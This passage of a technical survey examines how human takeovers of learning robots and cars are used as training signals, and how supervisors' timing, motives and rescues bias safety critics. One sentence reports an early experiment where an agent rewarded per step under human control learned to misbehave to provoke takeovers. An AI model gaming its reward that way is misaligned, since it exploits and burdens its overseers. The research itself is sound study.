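Yin and colleagues use takeovers in a more limited way in WHIRL, their system for a robot hand mounted on an arm. The robot starts with a policy that imitates 15 to 30 demonstrations of the task, and reinforcement learning adds small corrections to that policy's actions. An operator can press a pedal to take control, then move the arm with a 3D mouse and the hand with a glove. The system records the state of the pedal at every step.

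A world model receives the state and the proposed action, and predicts the next state, the reward, the probability d that the episode terminates, and the probability p that the operator will be in control. Five networks predict the next state separately, and the disagreement between them, u, shows how unfamiliar the situation is. The predictions feed into an additional objective for the policy:

J = r − 1.0 · d − 0.4 · p − 1.0 · u

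Here r is the predicted reward, which is 10 for success and −0.01 for any other step. The policy still mainly maximises its ordinary estimate of return. J has a weight of 0.4 and counts for less where the world model is uncertain.

An action that raises the probability of a takeover from 0.1 to 0.6 lowers J by 0.2, as much as a rise of 0.2 in the probability of termination. An increase of two percentage points in the chance of immediate success would offset this. The takeover term therefore only weakly steers the policy away from states where the operator tends to step in.

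One step lasts a twentieth of a second, so almost all of the foresight in this prediction comes from the operator. The training label also stays at 1 until the operator hands back control, so steps in which the operator is successfully rescuing the grasp count as takeover steps, and the policy may learn to avoid some good states. The driving system of Li, Peng and Zhou avoids this by counting only the first step of each takeover.

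Yin and colleagues tested the finished policies on five real-robot tasks with the pedal switched off. The operator could stop the robot in an emergency but not help it.

| Task | Imitation only | RL without takeovers | RL with takeovers | WHIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 20/30 | 25/30 | 25/30 | 30/30 |
| Pick up a LEGO object | 19/30 | 24/30 | 23/30 | 29/30 |
| Pick up and place an object | 13/30 | 19/30 | 18/30 | 27/30 |
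| Pull a drawer open | 11/20 | 14/20 | 15/20 | 19/20 |
| Open a drawer, put an object in, close it | 7/20 | 13/20 | 12/20 | 17/20 |

The system in the fourth column uses takeovers to train its value function but has no world model. It did no better than reinforcement learning without takeovers, while WHIRL did better than both on every task. WHIRL's advantage over the fourth-column system is significant at the 5 per cent level on the three pick-up tasks, but not on the two drawer tasks (p ≈ 0.09 and 0.08).

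WHIRL also needed less help during training. On Pull Drawer, the operator controlled 11.3 per cent of steps in the last five episodes without the world model and 1.8 per cent with it, a fall of 84 per cent, the largest among the five tasks.

These comparisons add the whole world model at once, so they can't show how much the takeover predictor contributes. To test that, Yin and colleagues set the predictor's weight in J to zero and changed nothing else. On both tasks they tried, Pick LEGO and Pull Drawer, the operator's share of control took longer to approach zero, and longer still without the world model. The takeover term therefore seems to speed up training, although on Pull Drawer it made things slightly worse at first, probably because the predictor had seen too few takeovers to be accurate. The success counts don't include the version without the term, so there is no evidence on whether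 it improves the finished policy.

These results come from one training run per method and task, with one operator. The significance tests account for luck in the 20 or 30 test attempts but not in training, and a second run of the same method might have produced a better or worse policy. The operator also knew which method was running. This could easily affect the share of steps under human control, which depends directly on the operator's decisions, but it should matter less for the tests with the pedal off.

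### Whether takeovers belong in the reward

WHIRL's takeover prediction affects the choice of action but not the reward or the targets that train the value function. Yin and colleagues consider the obvious alternative, which is to subtract a multiple of p from the reward, and reject it for several reasons:

- The operator's decisions depend on habit and attention as well as on risk. In the reward, a prediction of them would change which policy is best, and could teach the robot to avoid harmless states such as the open space on the way to an object.
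- The recursion would carry any error in the predictor back to all the states that lead up to it, and the value function would no longer estimate success at the task.
- The designer would have to balance the penalty against the reward for success separately for each task.

They add that the takeover term is easier to study on its own if a single weight can switch it off.

RLIF does the opposite, since takeovers are its entire reward and the recursion carries them back to earlier states. The two designs conflict less than they appear to because they start from different information. Yin and colleagues have a separate signal for success, which a takeover penalty could distort, whereas Luo and colleagues' robot has only the takeovers to learn from.

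Even with a separate signal for success, the argument seems to me too strong a claim for what WHIRL's design achieves.

Putting a penalty in the policy's objective keeps it out of the estimate of return, but the penalty still changes how the robot behaves as long as its weight is above zero.

The design also ignores takeovers more than one step ahead, as the corridor with the drop illustrates. Suppose the supervisor always takes over at cell 1, the run ends there, and γ is 0.9. RLIF's value is −0.5 at cell 2 and 0.5 × 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.225 at cell 3. WHIRL's takeover term is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 at cell 2 and zero at cell 3. If a robot at cell 3 could choose a safer route, RLIF's penalty would make that route score higher, while WHIRL's takeover term would make no difference.

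There is also some evidence that a takeover penalty in the reward can work well alongside a signal for success. In *Res-HIL*, Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm with a reward of 10 for success and penalties of 0.018, 0.03 and 0.05 on the three steps before a takeover, with the largest on the last step. The penalties apply only to the first two takeovers in an episode, so they total at most about 0.2, or 2 per cent of the reward for success, which keeps them from dominating it.

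On an easy peg-in-hole task, the robot reached 100 per cent success in 8 minutes with the penalties. Without them, its success rate was 92 per cent after 30 minutes, and it still needed regular help. Iavorskaia and colleagues did not try a penalty that affects only the choice of action, and Yin and colleagues did not try one in the reward, so neither experiment shows which kind of penalty is better.

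The case for keeping takeovers out of the value function is much stronger when takeovers earn a bonus. *Q-OIL* (2026) describes a method that adds a positive reward during takeovers to draw the robot towards the human's corrections. If a single value function learned from this bonus, the recursion would pass it back to the mistakes that caused the takeover, reinforcing them. The method therefore trains a second value function on the task reward alone and uses it to estimate the reward after the current step.

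In an early experiment, Peng and colleagues gave a reward of +1 for every step under human control, and the agent learned to misbehave so that the human would always take over. A penalty passed back by the recursion instead discourages the actions that led to the takeover.

### Takeovers that come after the failure

The takeovers described so far mark failures that the supervisor expected and usually prevented, but some supervisors step in only after a failure has happened. In the main text of the WHIRL paper, Yin and colleagues have the operator step in before a drop. The more detailed procedure in the appendix has the operator step in when the hand has dropped the object or visibly lost its grip, and the object is still within reach. Under that procedure, some takeover labels mark actual drops and others mark failures that the operator prevented.

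A critic trained on these labels is still a takeover critic because it predicts takeovers, but its output relates to failure differently. The table shows the undiscounted probability of a takeover from each cell for three hypothetical supervisors in the corridor. The first always takes over at cell 1. The second does so half of the time, and otherwise takes over only if the robot falls. The third always waits for a fall.

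| Cells from the drop | Always in time | In time half of the time | Only after a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

When the supervisor always reacts too late, as in the last column, the takeover critic's output is identical to a failure critic's, so it no longer gives an earlier warning. In the middle column, a third of all takeovers follow a fall, but the critic's output does not show this.

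An engineer can recover part of the missing information by recording whether the failure had already happened when the supervisor took over. Of 100 robots that reach cell 1 under the supervisor in the middle column, 50 are taken over in time, 25 are taken over after falling, and 25 leave safely. Without a supervisor, 50 of the 100 would have fallen. If the log contains only the 75 takeovers, an engineer can infer only that this number is between 0 and 75. Marking the 25 falls as well narrows the range to between 25 and 75.

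Some researchers deliberately combine the two events. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a robot +10 for success and −1 for either a safety violation or the step before a takeover. This is reasonable if the aim is only to train a policy that avoids both, but as a measure of risk, the −1 label changes meaning between experiments. It marks violations and takeovers in simulation, but only takeovers on the real robots, where the researchers did not allow violations. A value function trained in one setting would not estimate the same quantity as one trained in the other.

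Late takeovers can also make a detector look better than it is. *ValueFormer* (2026) reports on a network that detects a robot's mistakes, trained on manual annotations with or without labels from takeovers. The data came from 134 attempts at one task, with 333 takeovers. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 5 per cent of frames, the network flagged 35 per cent of mistakes before the operator reacted when trained on annotations alone, and 95 per cent when trained with takeover labels as well. The median warning time rose from 1.2 to 2.4 seconds.

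The test labels also came from takeovers, and *ValueFormer* acknowledges that the results therefore measure agreement with the operator, not with an independent record of failures. The warning time also depends on the operator, because it is measured up to when the operator took control. If an operator reacts two seconds after the robot drops something, an alarm one second after the drop would count as one second of warning.

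## When people take over, and how closely that tracks danger

Designers of learning methods usually assume a takeover rule φ(s, a), as Luo and colleagues did for their simulated supervisors. The rule describes how real people behave, so researchers can instead measure it and find out how often people take over for reasons other than danger.

### Four reasons to take over

A supervisor may take over because of:

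- imminent harm, when something is about to break or someone is about to get hurt
- stalled progress, when the robot is stuck or getting nowhere
- dislike of the robot's manner, when it moves in a way that seems odd or wasteful but would still work
- distrust, when the supervisor expects a failure because of the robot's record, whatever it is doing now

A safety critic should learn only from takeovers made to prevent imminent harm. Takeovers prompted by a stall should be included only when standing still is dangerous, as it is for a car on a level crossing. A person who takes over out of distrust may be right to distrust the robot, but the distrust applies to the robot as a whole, so the takeover gives the critic little information about which actions are dangerous.

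If the log records the reason for each takeover, the undiscounted estimate splits into parts:

Q = Q_harm + Q_stall + Q_manner + Q_distrust

Each part is the probability that the run ends in a takeover for that reason. An engineer could train a critic on Q_harm alone, but takeovers for other reasons would still affect its estimates. Suppose the supervisor in the corridor always takes over at cell 1 because of the drop, and also stops 40 per cent of the robots at cell 2 because they seem slow. For a robot at cell 3, the probability of a takeover is 0.20 for slowness and 0.15 for harm. If the supervisor didn't stop robots for slowness, the probability of a takeover for harm would be 0.25, because some of the runs stopped at cell 2 would have reached cell 1.

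### Stalled progress

Few logs record why a person took over, so researchers have to infer the reason from behaviour. In *Q-OIL*'s human study, eight people familiar with operating robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three manipulation tasks. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 transitions. For each task, the researchers also trained a reference policy and its value functions, V\*(s) for states and Q\*(s, a) for actions. V\* rises as the robot gets closer to completing the task.

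If people reacted to single bad actions, the robot's action should have looked worse than usual, compared with the best one available, just before a takeover. In fact, this comparison gave nearly the same result whether or not a takeover followed. The change in V\* over the preceding steps separated the two cases better, because takeovers tended to follow a plateau or a drop. The researchers therefore model the supervisor like this:

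- the probability of a takeover at step t is α if V\*(s_t) − V\*(s_{t−k}) < δ
- otherwise it is β

Here k is the number of steps the supervisor looks back, δ is the least progress they will accept, and α and β are the takeover probabilities with and without a stall. This rule depends on the recent past. A gripper that has just arrived above a cup and one that has hovered there for five seconds may be in the same state and take the same action, but the second is more likely to trigger a takeover. A critic that receives only the current state and action can't distinguish the two cases.

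To validate the model, the researchers had four people supervise six learning algorithms on two tasks, then ranked the algorithms by final success rate. Simulated supervisors who followed the progress rule produced the same ranking (a rank correlation of 1.0). Results on data held back from fitting show that predicting individual takeovers was much harder.

| Model of the supervisor | Predicted takeovers that were real | Real takeovers that it predicted |
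|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Reacts to a poor action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Reacts to stalled progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |

The progress rule is the best of the three, but more than four out of five of the takeovers it predicted did not happen. *Q-OIL* describes the participants as stepping in when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow to progress. If they were told to do so, the finding partly reflects those instructions. A drop in V\* can also mean that the robot has just let go of an object, so the rule mixes stalls with failures.

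When asked why they intervene, people also mention stalls. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people watch a simulated robot explore tunnels, with one chance per mission to redirect it. Participants said they stepped in because the robot had stopped, was taking an inefficient route or had met an obstacle. One participant waited 10 to 20 seconds whenever the robot got stuck, because it sometimes freed itself. Novices stepped in earlier than experienced operators, although the most experienced group had only five people.

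A takeover critic trained on data like these partly predicts slowness. A controller that treated the critic's output as a measure of risk might block a harmless pause and allow a quick but dangerous movement. However, both studies used simulated robots, so a late takeover could not injure anyone or damage anything. The finding may not carry over to driving or heavy machinery, where a late takeover can do both.

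### Takeovers on the road

Drivers often take over for reasons unrelated to danger. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with assisted steering and speed control. About 60 per cent coincided with a turn, a lane change or a stop at a light or sign. Most of these drivers probably took over to make the manoeuvre, not because they had a complaint about the car. A critic trained on all the takeovers would therefore learn to predict them at junctions, even where there was no danger.

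Near-collisions were rare. In the five seconds after the takeover, time to collision (the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing) fell below two seconds in 142 of the 3,662 takeovers with a usable measurement, or about 4 per cent. This figure can't show how many takeovers were necessary, because it reflects the driver's own braking and nobody knows what the assistance system would have done.

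Danger affects when drivers take over. Wang and Zhou fitted a model to the way drivers braked after taking over, then used it to predict how a human would have handled the second before each moment of assisted driving. They compared the predicted and actual closing speeds, each divided by the gap. The odds of a takeover in the next quarter-second rose by about 20 per cent for every 0.01 per second by which the actual figure exceeded the predicted one. Adding this measure to a model that already included the closing speed and the gap improved its predictions only slightly, from 0.756 to 0.765 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

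### Manner and distrust

Some evidence suggests that people also respond to how a robot moves. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, used 3,585 corrections that 120 people made by pushing a real robot arm as it placed shapes into holes. A network predicted the timing of corrections better from seven features of the motion, such as its directness and smoothness, than from the efficiency of the path alone. Leaving out the distance to the goal improved most of the predictions. The arm followed smooth planned paths, so there were probably few stalls to detect. A crooked path can also be a sign that the robot is heading for the wrong hole, so the result doesn't show whether people corrected the arm because they disliked its motion or because they reasonably expected it to fail.

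The researchers conclude that decisions to intervene depend on the history of the motion as well as its current state. This agrees with *Q-OIL*, but the researchers' main comparison varied the features and gave both networks the full history, so it did not directly test whether history matters.

In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) assigned 60 people to supervise either a robot that would succeed in 25 per cent of its attempts without help or one that would succeed in 75 per cent. They found the opposite of what they had expected, which was that people would distrust the less capable robot and correct it unnecessarily.

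| Robot | Coming failures that people corrected | Coming successes that people corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in 25% of attempts | 88.7% | 2.0% |
| Succeeds in 75% of attempts | 97.2% | 9.8% |

The researchers suggest that people held the better robot to a higher standard than the poorer one. The labels used to train a takeover critic can therefore change in meaning as the robot improves, even if the supervisor stays the same.

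The researchers had planned every movement in the experiment, so they knew which attempts would have failed. This let them measure both missed failures and false alarms, which an ordinary takeover log does not allow. However, the failures were misplaced shapes, and people might be less forgiving of a robot that performs poorly and could hurt them.

### A model of stopping for danger

A designer who wants to recover danger from takeovers needs a formula that connects the two. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, propose one for a supervisor whose only option is to stop the agent:

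P(stop in state s) = 1 − exp(−α · D(s))

D(s) is the total danger the supervisor expects from state s onwards if the agent continues with its policy, with later danger discounted by a factor γ. Both α and γ describe the supervisor, and a higher value of either makes the supervisor stop the agent earlier. The policy may be the one the supervisor believes the agent has, so distrust of that policy can raise D(s) for the same state.

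If danger is 1 for a failure that ends the episode and 0 otherwise, D is the risk that a failure critic estimates. Without discounting, the corridor shows how much the supervisor's caution matters.

| Cells from the drop | Risk of falling | Chance of a stop, α = 1 | Chance of a stop, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.92 |

An engineer who knew α could reverse the formula to calculate each cell's risk from the frequency of stops there. Without α, the engineer can't tell a cautious supervisor in a safe place from a relaxed one in a dangerous place. The formula also assumes that danger is the only reason to stop. If the supervisor stops a robot because it is stuck in a harmless corner, the calculated risk there will be too high.

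To test the model, Poletti and colleagues showed 100 volunteers nine videos of a simulated agent moving among hazards. The volunteers said whether they would stop it and, if so, when. The researchers compared the responses to four of the videos with the model, fixing α at 1 and trying several values of γ. In three of the four, the median human stopping time was close to the model's time for at least one value of γ. This is modest support, because trying several values gave the model several chances to match each video. The volunteers were also judging recordings, with no control over the agent and no penalty for stopping it too often.

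In a separate experiment, Poletti and colleagues trained an agent with stop signals, and it earned about five times as much reward as the best agent trained without them. The signals came from a program that followed the formula exactly, so the experiment shows that an agent can learn from such a supervisor, but it doesn't show that people behave like that program.

### Different timing for the same danger

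Even a supervisor with only one reason to step in won't always do it at the same moment. For GAINS, the method that gives a robot −1 just before a takeover, Zhang and colleagues collected 100 videos of robot failures. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would intervene. More than half of the marks differed by over 10 frames, or a third of a second. For one operator, 13 per cent differed by over 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds. The danger in each video was the same every time, so all of this variation came from the operators.

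An ordinary critic averages such variation into one number. GAINS uses a distributional critic, which estimates the spread of possible returns as a set of quantiles, the values below which given fractions of the returns fall. Each of the critic's two networks outputs 25 quantiles. During training, the method discards the highest estimates of future return, since critics tend to overestimate it.

The robot's policy proposes several actions, and GAINS executes the one whose lower quantiles have the highest average. Suppose one action leads to success half of the time, with a return of 10, and to a takeover the other half, with a return of −1. Another action always returns 4. The first has the higher mean, 4.5 against 4, but its lower half averages −1, so GAINS chooses the second.

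In a simulated task of arranging boxes, removing this cautious choice lowered the success rate by 13.4 per cent and added 28 safety violations on average over a training run. The experiment supports caution when returns are uncertain, but the spread can come from the operator's timing, luck in the task or real differences in danger, and GAINS does not separate them. It also cannot correct for an operator's consistent habits. If an operator always steps in when the robot is slow, the takeover penalty will appear reliably in the estimates for slow, safe actions.

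### Written rules

A more direct way to improve the labels is to tell the supervisor when to take over, as Yin and colleagues did with their robot hand. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction*, wrote a more detailed protocol for a simulated robot that fits windows into wall openings. The operator watches for:

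- loss of visible clearance around the window
- uneven contact that suggests wedging
- unstable suction
- stalled insertion
- repeated attempts to reinsert the window
- long contact without progress

The protocol forbids takeovers for behaviour that is only slightly inefficient, which should prevent most takeovers by operators who merely dislike how the robot behaves. Listing observable cues should also reduce takeovers based on general distrust. The operator must judge the cues from the same camera images and robot measurements that the policy receives, so a critic with those inputs may be able to learn why each takeover happened.

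The protocol also distinguishes safety takeovers from coverage interventions. Operators use a safety takeover to prevent a situation the robot probably can't recover from, and a coverage intervention to create a rare but low-risk situation that the robot can learn from. A safety critic should count only the safety takeovers. If the log marks both the same way, the critic will learn to treat some harmless situations as dangerous.

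Three of the six cues still concern stalled progress. That makes sense for this task because a jammed window is a failure, but the same list would be a poor guide to danger for a robot that can safely wait. After 12 to 15 minutes of human control, the robot had learned to fit the window in every test. One operator gave all the demonstrations and made all the takeovers, and Jin and colleagues did not compare the written rule with free judgement, so it is unknown how much the rule helped.

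No rule can remove reaction delay. In the driving data, the average time to collision in takeovers with braking kept falling until about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off. An engineer can shift labels earlier by a typical delay, but the repeated markings in the GAINS study suggest that no single correction will fit every takeover. The recorded time of a takeover also depends on the equipment. Wang and Zhou found that in about two-thirds of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver had started to act before the system registered the change, usually by less than a tenth of a second.

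Missed dangers are harder to correct because the log doesn't record them. An operator may look away, fail to recognise a hazard or face one that the rule doesn't mention, and the critic then learns that the action was safe unless a recorded failure follows. Replaying old videos can reveal inconsistent timing, but not a hazard that the operator overlooks every time. To estimate how often operators miss dangers, an engineer needs trials with known outcomes. In the shape-placing experiment, which had such trials, people failed to stop 11.3 per cent of the poorer robot's impending failures.

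## Failures that a takeover prevents are missing from the data

When a supervisor successfully takes over from a robot, the log records the takeover and no failure, but not what the robot would have done next. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a survey of robots that improve their own learning, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out that an intervention may prevent the failure that would have revealed a weakness. They advise engineers to mark unobserved outcomes as unknown and never to count them as evidence that a component worked.

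### What a failure critic learns under supervision

Suppose 1,000 robots reach cell 1 of the corridor, one step from the drop. Without a supervisor, 500 would fall, but none do if the supervisor always takes over there. If an engineer records each takeover as the safe end of a run, the data contains no failures, and a failure critic trained on it learns a risk of zero at all three cells.

If the supervisor misses 10 per cent of the robots, 100 carry on and 50 of those fall. The critic learns a risk of 50/1,000 = 0.05 at cell 1, a tenth of the unsupervised risk. Both estimates are accurate for a robot with this supervisor but far too low for a robot on its own.

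The engineer can get a better estimate by treating each takeover as a missing outcome. The critic then learns about cell 1 only from the 100 robots that nobody stopped. Half of them fell, so the estimate is 0.5, and the recursion propagates the correct values back to cells 2 and 3. Statisticians get the same answer by weighting each of the 100 robots as ten, because the supervisor lets one robot in ten through.

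This works only if the supervisor's misses are unrelated to danger. Suppose the supervisor can see which robots are sliding but the critic can't. The supervisor lets through 10 of the 500 robots that would fall and 90 of the 500 that wouldn't. The miss rate is still 10 per cent, but only 10 of the 100 unstopped robots fall, so the critic learns a risk of 0.1. The better a supervisor is at picking out real danger, the more the critic underestimates the risk. If the supervisor never misses, the data contain no outcomes at cell 1, and the critic has to extrapolate from other states.

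### How the two probabilities are related

Let T be the probability that the supervisor takes over at some point in a run. Let R be the probability that the robot would have failed after that point if the supervisor had left it alone, averaged over the situations in which takeovers happen. If every path to failure passes through a takeover, then

probability of failure without a supervisor = T × R

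From cell 2, T and R are both 0.5, which gives 0.25, the same value as the recursion. From cell 3, the result is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

Real supervisors miss some dangers. Every failure of an unsupervised robot is either one that the supervisor would have interrupted or one that the supervisor would have missed. If M is the probability of a missed failure, then

probability of failure without a supervisor = T × R + M

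If a supervisor misses 10 per cent of robots at random, T from cell 2 falls to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and M is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.025. The total is still 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.025 = 0.25. The formula counts only the first takeover in each run and assumes the robot behaves the same up to that point whether or not anyone is watching.

A takeover critic estimates T, and a failure critic that treats takeovers as safe endings estimates M, but neither estimates R. Because R lies between 0 and 1, the true risk lies between M, the result of treating every takeover as a safe ending, and M + T, the result of treating every takeover as a failure. From cell 2, that range is 0.025 to 0.475.

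R can also differ from place to place. If most takeovers near a barrier prevented a crash but hardly any at traffic lights did, using a single average R would make the lights look too dangerous and the barrier too safe.

### When a rescue counts as a success

The missing outcome can also make a bad action look good. In an example from *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a grasp starts to slip, then a person takes over and completes the lift. If the reward of 1 arrives 20 steps after the slip, an ordinary value function with a discount of 0.99 gives the action that caused the slip a value of 0.82.

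*TORL-VLA* (2026) describes a robot arm that uses a second critic to avoid this error. A vision-language-action model with touch sensing proposes the arm's movements, and a small network refines them in chunks of 10 actions, which take half a second. The task critic estimates the return in the usual way. The other critic, which *TORL-VLA* calls intervention-censored, trains towards this target for each chunk:

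y = G − C · m + (1 − d) · (1 − m) · γ¹⁰ · Q′

G is the discounted reward during the chunk, C is the cost of a takeover (set to 1), d is 1 if the episode has ended, and γ is 0.99. Q′ is the critic's value for the next chunk, taken as the lower of two networks' estimates. The boundary mask m is 1 if the robot controlled most of this chunk and a person controlled most of the next one. Otherwise m is 0, and the target is the ordinary one.

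When m is 1, the censored critic's target leaves out the value of everything after the takeover. Suppose the next chunk has a value of 0.9 because the person is about to succeed. The task critic's target for the robot's last chunk is then 0.99¹⁰ × 0.9 ≈ 0.81, while the censored critic's target is −1. The refining network is trained to raise the task critic's estimate, but it is penalized whenever the censored critic gives its chunk a lower value than the chunk the base model proposed.

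This critic assigns the same cost to every takeover, as if R were equally high everywhere, so it does not recover the missing outcome. *TORL-VLA* lists this as a limitation, since the method assumes that a takeover reliably signals a coming failure.

In the experiments, the robot had 30 attempts at each of three tasks: placing a coffee cup in a tight holder, locking a latch and placing an egg. The full system succeeded 30, 29 and 30 times. Without the censored critic, it succeeded two to four fewer times on each task. A difference that small on one task could easily be chance. But the total across the three tasks fell from 89 out of 90 to 81 or fewer, which is harder to explain by chance in the tests. Chance in training could still have contributed.

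An appendix covers the locking stage in more detail, where 165 chunks in the data came just before a takeover. The table shows how well each critic separates these from the robot's other chunks. The last column is the probability that the critic rates a random pre-takeover chunk as worse than a random other chunk, so 0.5 is chance.

| Critic, and the action it rates | Average value, no takeover next | Average value, takeover next | Separation |
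|---|---|---|---|
| Censored critic, action taken | 0.07 | −1.00 | 0.999 |
| Censored critic, base model's proposal | −0.01 | −0.57 | 0.913 |
| Censored critic, final policy's action | 0.09 | −0.27 | 0.806 |
| Task critic, action taken | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.621 |

The task critic hardly distinguishes the two groups, as expected if it gives the robot credit for rescues. The censored critic's 0.999 is weaker evidence than it looks, because that critic had trained on these same chunks with a target close to −1. The final policy's better score has a similar weakness, because the policy had trained to score well on the same critic used to evaluate it here.

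The takeovers are better evidence. In the last 50 training episodes, the operator took over an average of 7.5 times per episode with the censored critic and 13.1 times without it. With the censored critic, 40 per cent of episodes had no takeover, compared with 12 per cent without it. These figures still depend on when the operator chose to step in, so they don't show directly that the robot would have failed less often on its own.

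### Leaving the outcome blank

*Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats the outcome of the robot's steps before a takeover as unknown. One of its networks predicts the probability that the current policy will complete the task from a given state. If nobody takes over, every step in the episode is labelled with the final outcome. If somebody does, only the robot's steps after the last takeover get that label. The robot's earlier steps have no outcome label, and the person's steps serve as examples to imitate. This also means the person's corrections aren't labelled as failures if the episode fails anyway.

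Leaving a label blank can still bias the estimate. In each round, Fang and colleagues collect 100 attempts. The operator rescues about half of the failing attempts, and the rest stay in the data as failures. Suppose 60 attempts succeed unaided, the operator rescues 20, and 20 fail.

| Label before the takeover in the 20 rescued attempts | Estimated success rate without help |
|---|---|
| Success | 80/100 = 80% |
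| None | 60/80 = 75% |
| Failure | 60/100 = 60% |

All 20 rescued attempts were failing, so the correct figure is 60 per cent. Leaving them out gives 75 per cent because it removes only failing attempts. An engineer could correct for this by counting each recorded failure twice, provided the operator chose at random which failing attempts to rescue. If half of the rescues had been unnecessary, the correct figure would be 70 per cent, which none of the three labels would give.

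This bias may do little harm in the method of Fang and colleagues, which compares the estimates for neighbouring states to decide how much weight each action gets in training. It would matter more for a critic that blocks actions above a fixed risk threshold. After several rounds of training, the method's success rates on three two-armed tasks rose from 36 to 92 per cent, from 44 to 88 per cent and from 12 to 38 per cent. No comparison changes only the labelling rule, so the rule's share of the gain is unknown.

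A designer can also combine the two approaches. *ValueFormer* labels the last 1.5 seconds before a takeover as bad and leaves the preceding 3.5 seconds out of that part of the training, because it is unclear when the trouble began.

### Recovery policies hide failures too

A failure critic can have the same problem with no human involved. Thananjeyan and colleagues trained a critic for Recovery RL that estimates the combined risk of the task policy and the recovery policy. If the recovery policy takes control at cell 1 and gets the robot out safely 95 per cent of the time, the robot's risk of falling from cell 2 is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, although the task policy alone would fall with probability 0.25. A low estimate may therefore mean that the task policy is safe on its own or that the recovery policy prevents most of its failures.

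For a robot that keeps its recovery policy, the combined risk is the right quantity to estimate. Unlike a human supervisor, who will often leave eventually, a recovery policy is software that can stay with the robot permanently. The estimate becomes misleading if an engineer removes the recovery policy, replaces it with a weaker one, or treats the estimate as a measure of how safe the task policy has become.

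Nothing prevented the staged failures in the offline data, so the critic can learn from them that one more step forward at cell 1 is dangerous. But once the critic starts to block that step, the robot stops taking it, and new data no longer show the danger. In Object Extraction, only 363 of the 20,000 offline transitions contained a violation. These transitions stay in the critic's memory during task training, but their share shrinks as protected steps accumulate. An engineer can keep training the critic on failures by sampling them more often or, in a simulator, by occasionally switching off the recovery policy.

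### Simulating what would have happened

A simulation can estimate R directly by continuing the run as if nobody had taken over. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, did this for self-driving cars in and around Phoenix. The cars drove 6.1 million miles in 2019 with a trained operator in the driver's seat, and another 65,000 miles in 2019 and 2020 with nobody there. Each time an operator switched off the automation, which Waymo calls a disengagement, the researchers worked through these steps:

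1. They gave the driving software the car's position and motion at that moment, along with the recorded sensor data, and simulated how it would have continued.
2. They checked whether the simulated car would have overlapped with the recorded path of any other road user.
3. If it did, they replaced that road user's recorded path with the output of a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid a collision.
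4. If the two still touched, they estimated how severe the impact would have been.

Step 3 prevents some false collisions. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian who doesn't intend to cross, and the operator takes over to maintain speed. The driver behind then has no reason to brake. In a simulation where the car slows down, that driver's recorded path would run into the car, although a real driver would probably have braked.

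More than 99.9 per cent of disengagements led to no contact in simulation, so R was below 0.001. Since 27 did lead to simulated contact, there must have been more than 27,000 disengagements, compared with only 46 real or simulated contacts with an operator on board. A critic that treated every disengagement as a collision would therefore overstate the risk by a factor of more than 500.

The record of real contacts was systematically incomplete. The table covers all 47 events, including one real collision with nobody in the driver's seat. Two events in the simulated column were real contacts that turned out worse in simulation without the operator.

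| Type of contact | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Vehicles crossing or turning | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Other | 2 | 4 |

Operators seem to have prevented nearly all the collisions with crossing or turning vehicles but few of the rear-end ones, probably because they could do little about a driver approaching from behind. A failure critic trained only on real contacts would learn mainly about rear-end collisions and almost nothing about junctions. It would also miss five of the eight collisions serious enough to set off an airbag, because those five were simulated.

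These results depend on assumptions about how other people would have behaved. For simplicity, Schwall and colleagues used models that give a single response to each situation, although real drivers vary in how quickly they react. In one case, they assumed that a wrong-way driver would have taken no evasive action, because their behaviour suggested impairment or fatigue. The simulated car stopped, and the other vehicle hit it at 29 mph. If no overlap appeared in step 2, the researchers counted no contact, even though other drivers might have acted differently without the takeover.

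Schwall and colleagues call the simulations informative but not definitive. The simulations look only a few seconds ahead, so they are more reliable but can miss dangers that develop slowly. The companion report *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) also names human reactions as a difficulty, and says that Waymo does not consider either simulation or driving enough on its own to decide that a car is ready.

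The researchers ran the software version that was in the car at the time. The latest version had already been improved using lessons from the same disengagements, so its results on them could have been misleading. An engineer who wants to train a critic for a newer policy would have to simulate that policy and account for this possible bias.

A robot arm needs a simulator that handles slipping, wedging and soft objects well, which can be harder than predicting a car's path. *FailPoint-X* (2026) avoids guessing the outcome by recording the failure before the takeover. The robot first fails without help. An annotator then marks an interval, usually 10 to 40 frames long, from the earliest moment the failure may have begun to a moment when it had certainly happened. A person takes over, starting from each of 10 frames chosen at random in that interval, and tries to finish the task.

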